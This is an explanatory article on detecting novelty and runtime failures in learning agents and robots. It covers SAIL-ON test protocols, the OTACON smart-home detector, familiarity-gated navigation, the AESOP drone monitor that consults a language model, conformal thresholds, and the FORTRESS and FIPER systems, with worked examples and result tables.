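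An agent can choose its actions confidently even when its world model is badly wrong, so its hesitation is not a reliable sign that its world has changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the novelty score with the entropy of the agent's choice of action, which is high when the agent has no clear preference, and found that the two were only weakly related.

### Gaps in training and rare events

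The score also rises when the world model is poor, even if the world has not changed. Early in training, the agent flags everything. A trained agent can still have gaps in its experience, because it learns mostly about the places it tends to visit.

In one MiniGrid test, researchers disabled the goal, so the agent wandered back through the door it had entered by. It had always walked from left to right in training and had rarely seen the door from the other side, so it flagged that view as novel although the door was unchanged. Only 49% of its classifications were correct. Accuracy rose to 91% when the researchers trained it from both sides of the map. A model based on a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, took 13.4 steps on average to detect the frozen cars in Freeway. The researchers link this delay to states the model had seen too seldom in training.

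Random events cause a different error. Suppose the door has always jammed on 2% of attempts and the model has correctly learned this rate. For a jam, the left side of the bound is still 5.6 bits and the right side is 1 bit, so the agent flags every jam. If the door instead opened on half of all attempts, both sides would be 1 bit and the agent would never flag a jam. The bound therefore keeps the agent from flagging some random events, but not rare outcomes that are a normal part of the world.

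In *Metacognitive Mechanisms for Novelty Processing*, Burachas, Grigsby and colleagues propose raising the threshold when the model's prediction is uncertain. That helps with a noisy screen, but a prediction of 98% "open" is fairly certain, so a jam would probably still exceed the threshold. To learn that the lock has broken, the agent has to notice that jams have become more frequent, which takes several attempts.

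### Hidden changes in the middle of a test

Researchers who invent both a detector and the changes it must detect may unintentionally favour their own method. DARPA raised this problem in its call for proposals for a research programme, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019). It planned to have some teams build software that generated changes while others built the agents, so the agents would face changes their developers had not chosen, such as sevens suddenly becoming wild cards in poker. DARPA wanted to measure separately whether an agent recognised a change and how well it responded. It planned for the programme to last 42 months and end with a military application. The programme is now complete, according to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page.

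Pinto and colleagues describe a procedure for testing whether an agent notices that its world has changed. The agent works through a series of ordinary tasks, and the world changes at an unannounced point and stays changed. After each task, the agent reports its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred. The testers reset the agent between trials so that it cannot carry over what it learned about the change.

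Ordinary accuracy is misleading in such a test. If 10 tasks come before the change and 90 after it, an agent that always reports a change is right 90% of the time. Pinto and colleagues instead count a trial as correctly detected only if the agent raises at least one flag after the change and none before it. They measure delay as the number of changed tasks the agent needs to detect the change, averaged over the correctly detected trials.

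This rule is strict about false alarms. If an agent wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tasks, and these errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of completing 30 tasks without a false alarm and a 61% chance of completing 50. The results therefore depend on how long the ordinary period lasts, although Pinto and colleagues describe their measure as independent of it. The delay figure leaves out every trial in which the agent failed, so it needs to be read together with the share of correct trials.

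An agent that performs poorly after a change may have failed to notice the change or failed to adapt to it. The SAIL-ON protocol for images and video, *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, separates these two causes by running the tests in two versions, one in which the agent has to detect the change itself and one in which the testers tell it exactly where the change begins.

### Visitors and missing sensors in a smart home

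Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, applied the SAIL-ON approach to homes fitted with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. The agent had to work out from the readings which of 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping, the resident was doing. Each trial lasted 200 days and used data based on recordings from four real homes. A hidden change began between days 30 and 50. There were eight types of change, with 90 trials for each, and the developers did not learn what they were until after the evaluation.

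The OTACON system calculates the surprisal of each set of readings under a statistical model of the training data. It then looks for a lasting shift in the stream of surprisals, so a single odd reading need not trigger a flag. When it finds a shift, it estimates when the change began and retrains the activity recogniser on data collected after that point.

| Change | Correctly detected trials | Average delay in those trials | Trials with a false alarm |
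|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's routine shifts | 94% | 13.5 days | 3% |
| Visitors arrive | 91% | 0.9 days | 9% |
| Another resident's data mixed in | 90% | 6.5 days | 2% |
| Resident pretends to leave home | 87% | 18.7 days | 0% |
| Cold makes motion sensors misfire | 57% | 36.5 days | 11% |
| Activities speed up | 22% | 48.2 days | 0% |
| New sensors appear | 17% | 103.0 days | 0% |
| Sensors in one room go silent | 17% | 95.2 days | 1% |

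OTACON missed most of the sensor changes, but the changes it missed hardly affected its ability to recognise activities. Holder and colleagues call such changes nuisance novelties, and they designed OTACON to adapt only when performance suffers. That is reasonable if the only aim is to recognise activities, but a carer who relied on the bedroom sensors would still want to know that they had stopped working.

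In the first 20 days after visitors arrived, OTACON was 81% as accurate as a standard recogniser had been before the change. Over the whole period after the change, it averaged 92% of that earlier accuracy. The standard recogniser, which never retrained, was about two thirds as accurate as OTACON over the same period. For some other changes, OTACON exceeded the standard recogniser's original accuracy, though its developers had also tuned it more closely to the data.

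A common method that monitors for rising error rates raised a false alarm in at least 76% of trials for every type of change, even after tuning. Another method, which monitors individual features of the data, correctly detected the cold-weather change in 90% of trials, compared with 57% for OTACON, but it raised far more false alarms than OTACON for most other types of change.

Once OTACON had reported a change, the testers began to supply correct activity labels for up to half of the cases. This made the test easier than use in a real home, where somebody would have to provide those labels before the system could recover in the same way.

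### Retraining a robot while it works

A robot with a measurable reward can retrain without labels. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, used DreamerV3 to predict observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. If the average prediction error for either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the robot starts retraining its world model and its behaviour, using only experience collected after that point.

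After one of its joints was weakened, a simulated walker mostly recovered within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time. A simulated four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg walked steadily again after about four minutes, although one run never recovered. A controller moved from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale car drove jerkily and crashed at first. It stabilised after about eight minutes and needed about 40,000 steps to reach the rewards it had earned in simulation.

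They then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car began to spin out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average error in its predicted observations barely rose. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning had risen sharply, but averaging it with the other errors hid the increase. If one of 20 equal errors triples, for example, the average rises by only 10%. Monitoring each variable separately would reveal the problem sooner but create more chances for a false alarm.

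Retraining is risky for a physical machine because it may have to repeat a mistake several times before learning to avoid it. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a damaged inspection robot might do better to learn just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic.

The robot must also decide what to do with its old experience. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to train a simulated walker: on its full history, on only the latest 10,000 steps, or on a selection meant to keep a wide range of past experience. The table shows the average reward per episode after the change began.

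| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently lose half their strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently fails | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors repeatedly weaken and recover | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old experience helped after a permanent change but hurt when the old conditions returned. It also lowered the reward by 21% when nothing had changed, so a false alarm can hurt a robot's performance. In further tests of permanent weakening, discarding began to help only when the motors had lost between 40% and 50% of their strength. Yang and colleagues built a procedure that chooses between the full and the recent history by estimating the size and pattern of the change from the robot's own movements. The procedure works only on a completed recording, and they leave reliable detection during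 operation to future work.

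## A robot that drives fast only where its camera images look familiar

Retraining takes time, and a robot needs a safe way to behave until it has gathered enough data. It can follow a cautious rule wherever its surroundings look unfamiliar. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a small car that does this. One neural network predicts collisions from camera images, and another measures how closely each image resembles the training images. If the resemblance is poor, the car ignores the prediction and drives cautiously.

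The car drove 50% faster than a safe baseline in familiar types of environment and like the baseline in unfamiliar ones. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the route is familiar. If only half the distance is familiar, the average speed rises by 20%.

### What caution costs at a blind corner

*Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) describes the earlier, laser-guided version from which the car's planner was developed. A conventional safe planner assumes that any space the robot cannot see may contain an obstacle, so the robot must always be able to stop within the space it can see. In one of the paper's examples, this rule slows the car from 4 metres per second to 1 as it approaches a blind corner. But hallways usually continue around corners, and with a planner that had learned this, the car took the turn at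 6 metres per second.

The learned planner picks the action with the lowest total cost:

cost = time for the action + estimated time from there to the goal + penalty × probability of a collision.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10 seconds. A fast turn that reaches the goal in 4 seconds with a 5% risk of collision has an expected total of 4.5 seconds, and a slow turn that takes 6 seconds with no risk has a total of 6, so the car turns fast. If the risk were 30%, the fast turn's expected total would be 7 seconds and the car would slow down.

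The collision probabilities came from a simulator. It placed the car at random in a hallway map, chose an action and then searched for three further actions that would avoid the walls. If it found none, it labelled the action a collision. The car could therefore learn about high speeds without crashing.

With the penalty set just high enough to prevent crashes, the planner drove about 80% faster than the safe planner in 25 simulated hallway maps. On average, it exceeded the permitted stopping distance by 5.75 metres. A real car using this planner reached its goal on a cluttered route through a laboratory in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds for the safe planner, although its training data came only from simulated hallways.

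### From the hallway into the forest

These predictions are useful only where the car has relevant experience. Richter and colleagues estimated the probability of a collision as

(α + C)/(α + β + N),

where N is the number of similar training examples, each weighted by how similar it is, and C is the weighted number of those that ended in a collision. The constants α and β are imaginary collisions and safe outcomes, which work like the ones Laplace's estimate adds to each count. Here they encode the stopping rule. If the car can stop within the space it sees, α is zero, and otherwise it is positive. Together α and β add up to 5.

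Suppose the risk of a fast turn is 2% according to the training examples and 80% according to the stopping rule. With 100 similar examples the combined estimate is 6%, with five it is 41%, and with a tenth of an example it is 78%. The car returns gradually to the stopping rule as the number of similar examples falls.

The researchers tested this on simulated routes that led from a hallway into a forest, using a car that had trained only in hallways. With the stopping rule, the car reached the goal in all 25 trials, but without it, the car succeeded in only 12%. In the forest, the car without the rule had no similar examples and gave every action the same 50% risk. The penalty therefore no longer affected its choice, and it accelerated to full speed.

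Similarity in this version depended on four hand-coded quantities: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the average open distance ahead, the length of the straight free path and the speed. Richter explains in a doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, that the work moved to cameras because images contain useful information about places too far away for a robot to measure their shape reliably. But an image has thousands of pixels, and counting similar examples pixel by pixel fails for the same reason as counting identical game screens.

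### From a camera image to a choice of speed

Richter and Roy therefore used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, to measure familiarity. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2021) explains that a narrow middle layer, or bottleneck, limits how much information can pass through, so the network cannot just copy its input. It has to use regularities in its training images, such as the straight edges where a hallway's floor meets its walls, and these may not help it rebuild an image of a forest.

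The autoencoder rebuilds each new image. The car computes the mean squared error by subtracting each rebuilt pixel from the original, squaring the difference and averaging over all the pixels. If a row of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 comes back as 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, the error is 0.005. If a row with brightness 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 comes back as 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.09.

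The car then treats the image as novel if the error is above the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images, according to *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019). The car uses the learned collision prediction for a familiar image and the cautious prior for a novel one.

This threshold flags 1% of the training images by construction. The rate on new images of the same hallway will usually be higher, because the autoencoder tends to reconstruct its training images more accurately. Setting the threshold on nominal images kept out of training avoids this bias. Some false alarms are tolerable here because each one only delays the car slightly, while a missed novelty could cause a crash.

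### Why the predictor's own confidence is not enough

A separate novelty detector is useful because the collision network can output a probability close to 0 or 1 even for an image unlike anything in its training data.

Suppose a simple predictor computes a number x from each image and converts it into a probability that the path is clear, using the common formula 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). In training, x ranged from −1 to 1, which gave probabilities from 12% to 88%. An image from a new place might produce x = 5. The formula then gives 99.995%, a higher probability than any training image received, even though the predictor was never trained on images with x near 5.

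A designer can estimate uncertainty from the spread of predictions by training several networks (an ensemble), training each one on a different random sample of the data (bootstrapping), or randomly switching off parts of one network between predictions (dropout). Richter and Roy warned that these methods may not efficiently give accurate estimates for inputs very different from the training data. In the example above, five networks that had learned similar formulas would all give probabilities near 100%, so the estimated uncertainty would be misleadingly low.

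The autoencoder avoids this problem because it doesn't predict whether the path is clear. However, its novelty score applies to the collision network only if both networks trained on the same images. If a designer added images of a new building only to the autoencoder's training data, the car would drive fast there while relying on a collision network that had never trained on those images.

### How a new place becomes familiar

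The cautious rule also lets the car gather training data safely. According to Richter, the system can start with no training and label its own data, so nobody has to mark which images show a clear path. At first every place is unfamiliar, so the car drives slowly. As it trains on its recordings, the rebuilding errors fall for similar places, and the car can start to use its learned predictions there.

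The autoencoder scores only the image, not what the car is about to do. In the laser-guided version, speed was one of the four quantities that determined similarity, so a very fast approach to a familiar corner could count as unfamiliar. In the camera version, the designer has to make sure that the labels for a familiar scene cover high speeds as well as the low speeds at which the car first drove through it.

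### When the rebuilding error is misleading

Richter and Roy tested their car in fairly uniform surroundings and expected squared pixel error to work less well if the training images varied more. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with more than 45,000 images from a car on public roads in California. Their autoencoder's reconstructions of even familiar roads were so blurry that they were hard to tell from its reconstructions of an indoor model racetrack.

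Squared error works poorly here partly because it treats all pixel differences alike. Chen and colleagues made one copy of a road image brighter and added random noise to another, so that both had almost the same error, 90.6 and 91.7. They also compared the copies using structural similarity, which measures brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and gives 1 for identical images. The brighter copy scored 0.98 and the noisy one 0.64. Structural similarity suits a driving network better because a change in brightness usually affects such networks less than noise does.

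They also gave the autoencoder a map of the pixels that had most influenced the steering network, instead of the whole image. The map left out details such as the shapes of clouds. With both changes, rebuilt road images had an average similarity of about 0.7 to the originals, compared with almost 0 for the indoor images, and the detector flagged all 500 indoor test images. However, an indoor racetrack is easy to tell from a public road, and the separation was smaller when the novel images were noisy copies of familiar roads.

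Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) ran a harder comparison in *InFeR*, using 180 recorded ten-second runs. Half were ordinary, and half ended in a failed camera, a blocked path or a moving obstacle close to the robot. Methods based on rebuilding the camera image missed some blocked paths because a blocked view can have little detail, which makes it easy to rebuild. They also raised false alarms on scenes full of fine texture.

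The comparison is slightly unfair to Richter and Roy's design. Half of the runs took place in new offices and gardens, where a detector lost points for flagging an ordinary run. Richter and Roy's car was supposed to slow down in such places until it had trained on them. Wang and colleagues wanted a detector that ignored new scenery unless the change made the robot likely to fail.

### Measuring novelty inside the driving network

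InFeR puts the detector inside the network that drives the robot. The network compresses each image into a set of numbers and uses them to choose an action. During training, it learns to imitate a human driver while keeping as little other information about the image as possible. Details that don't affect driving, such as the texture of the floor, should therefore have less influence on the novelty score.

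The network represents each number as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training pulls these curves towards a standard one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The novelty score is the KL divergence between the two, which for a single number is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

If σ is 1, a mean of 0.5 scores 0.125 and a mean of 3 scores 4.5. An image's score is the sum of the scores for all its numbers.

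The best version of InFeR, which also uses earlier frames, was clearly better than all the other methods at detecting failures. A comparison by Wang and colleagues helps explain why. They scored the same images with the same autoencoder in two ways, by reconstruction error and by KL divergence. KL divergence worked better, so a large part of the weakness came from comparing pixels rather than from the autoencoder.

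Wang and colleagues also set the threshold differently. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per image adds up over a long drive, as it does over a long series of test tasks. They divided held-out ordinary runs into segments and measured the most that each segment's score rose above the average for that point in a segment. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of segments would ever exceed it. They argue that this guarantees the chosen false-alarm rate because the segments do not overlap. But segments from one drive share the same place and lighting, so the false-alarm rate on a new drive could be higher than intended.

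InFeR also traces the score back to the parts of the image that raised it. If the unfamiliar part is on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise, it retraces its recent movements. If several attempts fail, it asks a person for help. The table compares this method with choosing a manoeuvre at random after the same kind of flag, in 20 trials of each situation with a four-legged robot. A trial counts as a success if the robot recovered or, where it could not recover on its own, asked for help.

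| Situation | Success using the location | Success at random | Time using the location | Time at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fails | 100% | 100% | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Dead end | 95% | 75% | 11.3 s | 19.8 s |
| Blockage the robot can get around | 75% | 55% | 7.3 s | 12.1 s |
| Moving obstacle appears close by | 85% | 55% | 2.2 s | 2.3 s |

A gap of 20 percentage points amounts to only four trials, but the location helped in all three situations where it could. Adding the detector may have slightly reduced ordinary performance. The robot's success rate stayed at 90% on one standard navigation task and fell from 90% to 80% on another.

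### Switching to caution or adding it gradually

Richter and Roy's camera version either relies fully on its prediction or ignores it, depending on whether the error for an image is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.050, the car relies on the prediction at 0.049 and ignores it at 0.051, although the two images are almost equally familiar. An error that hovers around the threshold could make the car speed up and brake repeatedly. Ignoring the prediction also discards useful information, since a network that was not trained on images of a particular building may still recognise a wall there.

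The laser-guided version avoids the sudden change by blending its predictions with the stopping rule. In both versions, a flag raised halfway round a blind corner may still come too late, because a car that enters at 6 metres per second cannot stop within the space it sees. A designer can prevent this by allowing only actions that keep a fallback possible, as the drone in the next case does while it waits for a slower model.

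In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), Lütjens and colleagues let uncertainty directly influence a simulated robot's choice of action. The robot estimates its uncertainty with dropout and bootstrapping as it moves among pedestrians, and it passes more cautiously when one behaves in an unfamiliar way.

Suppose three networks estimate the risk of passing close to a pedestrian at 2%, 3% and 25%, and the risk of a wider path at 4%, 5% and 6%. If the planner adds the standard deviation to the average, the close pass counts as a 21% risk and the wide one as 6%. The robot can then take the wide path at normal speed, whereas a switch based on the whole image would slow it down on either path. But this approach relies on the methods that Richter and Roy distrusted. If all three networks wrongly estimated the risk of the close pass at 2%, the standard deviation would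 be zero and the robot would take no extra care.

Blending does not require uncertainty estimates of that kind. *SCALE* (2024) describes a robot that recovers from navigation errors by predicting where its possible movements would lead and heading for the least novel place. It computes novelty with random network distillation, the method that rewarded game-playing agents for finding new rooms, but it penalises high scores instead of rewarding them. This suits a lost robot that needs to return to somewhere it recognises. Always driving this way would stop the robot from learning about new places. Richter and Roy's car learns about them by entering them slowly.

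## A drone that compares each scene with stored experience and then consults a slower model

Richter and Roy's car slowed down for any unfamiliar image, whether or not it showed a hazard. A delivery drone that diverted to an emergency landing site for every unfamiliar object would complete few deliveries. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses two stages to decide whether to divert. A small language model checks every scene for novelty, and when it flags one, a much larger model evaluates whether the unfamiliar thing matters. While the larger model runs, the drone flies a path from which it can still reach several safe landing places.

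Sinha and colleagues designed AESOP for hazards that depend on what objects are and how they relate to the task. A drone's controller tracks position and speed, and it could land perfectly on a burning roof. Engineers cannot list every such case beforehand, but a large language model has usually learned enough from internet text to recognise a burning roof as a bad place to land.

### Scoring a scene by its closest match

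On the test drone, an object detector converts each camera image into a short list of objects and places, such as a ball on the ground. AESOP inserts the list into a fixed description of the drone and its task, and the small language model turns the text into an embedding. The operating history is a store of such embeddings from nominal observations.

The novelty score of a new embedding e is minus its cosine similarity to the closest stored embedding:

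score(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, rather than the hundreds in a real one, and the store holds (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A new embedding of (0.8, 0.6) has similarities of 0.8 and 0.96 to them, so it scores −0.96. An embedding of (−0.6, 0.8) has similarities of −0.6 and 0.28, so it scores −0.28. This score is higher, so the second embedding is more novel. Most of the tests used the five closest embeddings instead of one, which gives a single odd entry less influence.

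To set the threshold, AESOP scores each stored embedding against all the others and takes the 95% quantile, the smallest value at least as high as 95% of these scores. If it included each embedding in its own comparison, every embedding would match itself perfectly and score −1, and the resulting threshold of −1 would flag almost every new scene.

Leaving out one embedding is not enough if the store holds consecutive video frames. The frame just before or after is nearly identical, so the scores stay close to −1 and the threshold comes out too low. Leaving out a whole window of neighbouring frames fixes this, as with the readings from the stalled pump.

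### One false alarm a second

A threshold set at the 95% quantile is meant to flag 5% of ordinary scenes. The detector can check about 20 scenes a second on a computer small enough for a drone, so it would raise an average of one false alarm a second. If the scenes were independent, the chance of flying for ten seconds without a false alarm would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. The faster of the two large models that Sinha and colleagues timed took 3.1 seconds to answer. A drone that waited for each answer and then flew normally for an average of one second before the next flag would spend about three quarters of its time waiting.

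Real frames are not independent, so the flags arrive in clusters. A harmless but odd object that stays in view for ten seconds might cause 200 flags, and several minutes might then pass without any. Even if the average rate is still one flag a second, the drone could handle a whole cluster by querying the large model once and storing the answer. Sinha and colleagues left that kind of learning to future work.

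### A guarantee and its main assumption

The 95% quantile guarantees nothing about new observations. Sinha and colleagues suggested conformal prediction as a later improvement. It adjusts the quantile slightly so that the false-alarm rate is bounded, whatever the distribution of the scores. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that some early applications of the method were to nearest-neighbour detectors. AESOP's detector is also of this type.

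The simplest version scores n nominal observations that are not in the store and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the highest false-alarm rate the designer will accept. If these scores and the score of a new nominal observation are exchangeable, meaning that all n + 1 are equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them. Its chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is never more than α.

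With 20 calibration scores and α = 5%, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest score and the false-alarm rate is at most 1/21, or 4.8%. The ordinary 95% quantile would be the 19th-lowest score, which a new observation could exceed with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With fewer than 19 scores, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

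Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable. Frame 501 resembles frame 500 much more than it resembles frame 20, so a shuffled video is far less likely than the original. A drone that hovers over one lawn for ten minutes collects 12,000 scores, but they provide little information about how scores vary from place to place.

Conditions also change between calibration and use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment and operators' behaviour as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold for a robot at work.

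AESOP's driving tests show that gaps in stored experience can cause many false alarms. Sinha and colleagues used scenes from the CARLA driving simulator that imitate known causes of error in self-driving cars, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A detector that used image embeddings flagged 86% of the anomalous scenes and 5% of the ordinary ones when its store included ordinary scenes from every route. After the researchers removed the routes where anomalies occurred from the store, the detector flagged 57% of ordinary scenes because the streets looked new.

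Embeddings of text descriptions were less sensitive to the look of a street. With Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, the detector flagged 95% of anomalies, and its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19% on the unfamiliar routes. But Sinha and colleagues corrected the object detector's mistakes before computing these embeddings. Without the corrections, the text-based detector was right only about 70% of the time. The object detector had been trained on real photographs and often described the simulator's ordinary stop signs as pictures of stop signs, which was the anomaly it was supposed to reveal.

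Designers can avoid the problem of neighbouring frames by treating a whole run of the robot as one observation. They take the highest score in each nominal run and apply the conformal formula to these maxima. If the runs are exchangeable, at most a share α of new successful runs will contain a false alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* sets its thresholds from such maxima, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also states its bound for whole runs. However, an hour of video may yield only one calibration score, so a 5% guarantee requires at least 19 successful runs.

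*SentryVLA* (2026) notes that the guarantee for its score, which is used to choose a robot's actions, applies to single decisions and does not extend to a whole run. When conditions differ from those during calibration, the paper describes the score as a useful signal and claims no formal guarantee.

### Keeping several landings within reach

A flag is useful only if the drone can still act on the large model's answer when it arrives. AESOP uses model predictive control, which plans a path several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then replans from the new position. The designer marks recovery regions in advance, such as a parking lot and an open field, where the drone can land or hover for as long as necessary.

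At every step, the planner computes one path to the destination and others to the recovery regions. All of these paths must share their first step, so a step towards the destination always leaves the drone a safe alternative. The recovery paths must also coincide for as long as the large model might take to answer. After a flag, the drone follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down. Once the answer arrives, the drone either resumes the delivery or branches off to the region the model chose.

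Suppose two landing sites are 5 metres apart and the drone flies at up to 1.5 metres per second. It must reach either site within 4 seconds of a flag, and the model may take 1.5 seconds to answer. That leaves 2.5 seconds, in which the drone can fly 3.75 metres, ignoring the time it needs to accelerate. It must therefore be within 3.75 metres of both sites when the answer arrives. On the straight line between the sites, that condition holds along a 2.5-metre stretch, which the drone could easily leave if it kept flying at full speed while it waited.

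Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the chosen region in time if it starts with at least one safe option, moves as the planner predicts and gets the slower model's answer within the allotted time. They then simulated 500 flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment. AESOP reached the chosen region in all 500. A planner that kept recovery paths available but did not account for the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that searched for a path only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

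These percentages measure only the planner's performance, because a flight counted as a success if the drone reached the region the model chose, even if another choice would have been better. The simulation also assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, but the large models took much longer on the drone's hardware.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Plan the paths | 0.02 s |
| Find and describe objects in the image | 0.03 s |
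| Embed the description with MPNet | 0.03 s |
| Embed the description with Mistral | 0.32 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons about the hazard | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 reasons about the hazard | 18.9 s |

A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in one of the simulated flights, covers 47 metres in the time GPT-4 took to respond. The simulated planner planned only 4 seconds ahead, so it could not have kept a landing option available for that long.

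### Variety of experience matters more than quantity

MPNet, the small embedding model on the drone, has 110 million parameters. Sinha and colleagues tested it and eight other embedding models on written scenes from three imaginary settings: a warehouse, a road and the airspace of a flying taxi. The anomalies included a leaking bleach bottle on a conveyor belt, a blank speed limit sign and a large flock of birds.

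Accuracy rose quickly with the first stored scenes and then levelled off as the store grew. It rose much more steadily with the share of ordinary objects and situations that the store covered. This is because the detector scores each new scene by its distance from the nearest stored match, which the first example of a new kind of scene can reduce but a duplicate cannot. Random samples contain more and more repeats as they grow, so a thousand additional flights over the same field may improve the detector less than one flight over a harbour.

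In the flying-taxi test, the hardest of the three, MPNet classified 93% of scenes correctly with the 95% quantile as its threshold. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly when it answered immediately and 86% when it reasoned step by step first. The comparison favours MPNet because it could consult the store of ordinary scenes, while GPT-4 had only a description of the task. Sinha and colleagues argued that the store was too large to fit in GPT-4's context window. Later models have considerably larger windows.

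MPNet did less well in the driving simulator, where each scene contained more objects. It flagged 69% of the anomalies, compared with 95% for Mistral. MPNet's accuracy mostly fell as the number of objects in a scene rose. However, Mistral can process only about three descriptions a second on the drone's computer.

### Does the unfamiliar thing matter?

The large model's task is to separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. For example, a flying taxi should divert for a nearby fighter jet but not for an airliner on a known flight path. The table shows how often each model chose to divert in the flying-taxi test.

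| Model | Diverted for dangerous anomalies | Diverted for harmless anomalies | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 90% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, immediate answer | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2, immediate answer | 52% | 46% | 52% |

If the detector flags 95% of hazards and the large model recognises 89% of those, the drone responds to 85% of all hazards. The large model can remove false alarms but cannot recover a hazard that the detector missed, so the designer should set the detector's threshold lower than if the detector worked alone.

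For the real drone flights, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because of its speed. They sent it 500 test queries and allowed 4.3 seconds for an answer, which was long enough for 95% of the queries. They set the detector's threshold to flag at least 90% of the anomalies in a calibration set.

The drone's task was to land on a red box. It landed on a blue box instead when another drone was already on the red one, and flew to a holding zone in the air when both boxes were occupied. The detector's stored experience included drones on the ground but not on the boxes, and it flagged the difference. It also flagged a keyboard on the ground. The drone slowed down, then sped up again and landed on the red box after GPT-3.5 judged the keyboard harmless.

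These flights were demonstrations, too few to estimate a failure rate. No answer arrived late, but over many flights about 1 in 20 answers would, and the proof does not cover those cases. Sinha and colleagues did not settle what the drone should do if time runs out.

### Asking the slow questions before the emergency

Several generations of language models have since superseded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the 90% figure describes the technology of 2024. Newer models had better judgement but were not immediately faster. The same laboratory's next system, FORTRESS, used models from early 2025 that still took between 4 and 16 seconds to list the dangers in a scene. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system deals with this delay by querying the models during normal flight and storing their answers.

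AESOP also relied on recovery regions that a person had marked beforehand, and it did not check whether the route to them passed a fire. In FORTRESS, the designer writes only a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. Every so often, a model that can interpret images marks suitable roofs in the drone's view. Another model lists the kinds of danger to expect, such as high temperature or people nearby.

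FORTRESS compares new scenes with these named dangers and rejects a place if its description is closer to one of them than nearly all safe descriptions are. A ladder passes this test, but a person on a ladder is too close to "worker injury". AESOP instead flags a scene that is too far from everything safe. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS's comparison takes 0.01 seconds and finding a new path takes 1.3 seconds on average.

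Ganai and colleagues tested the comparison with descriptions from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The comparison's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe descriptions) was 90% with the best of three embedding models, but 73% and 66% with the other two. The method therefore depends heavily on the choice of embedding model, which the designer has to make before seeing any failures. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that judged each description on the spot, reached 87%.

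### When the robot is also unsure what to do

A robot can sometimes handle an unfamiliar scene well, and a flag then only interrupts its work. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that checks for a second sign of trouble that does not require a language model. FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the controller's choice of next movements is also uncertain.

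The controllers in this study learned their tasks by imitating demonstrations. FIPER computes its novelty score by applying random network distillation to the controller's own embeddings of the camera images. It trains the network on a small number of successful runs.

The second score is based on the many different plans these controllers can generate for the same scene. FIPER generates 30 to 256 plans, each covering the next 8 or 16 time steps. For each time step, it divides the space around the robot's hand into cells and finds the share p of plans that put the hand in each cell. It then computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, and adds it up over all the time steps.

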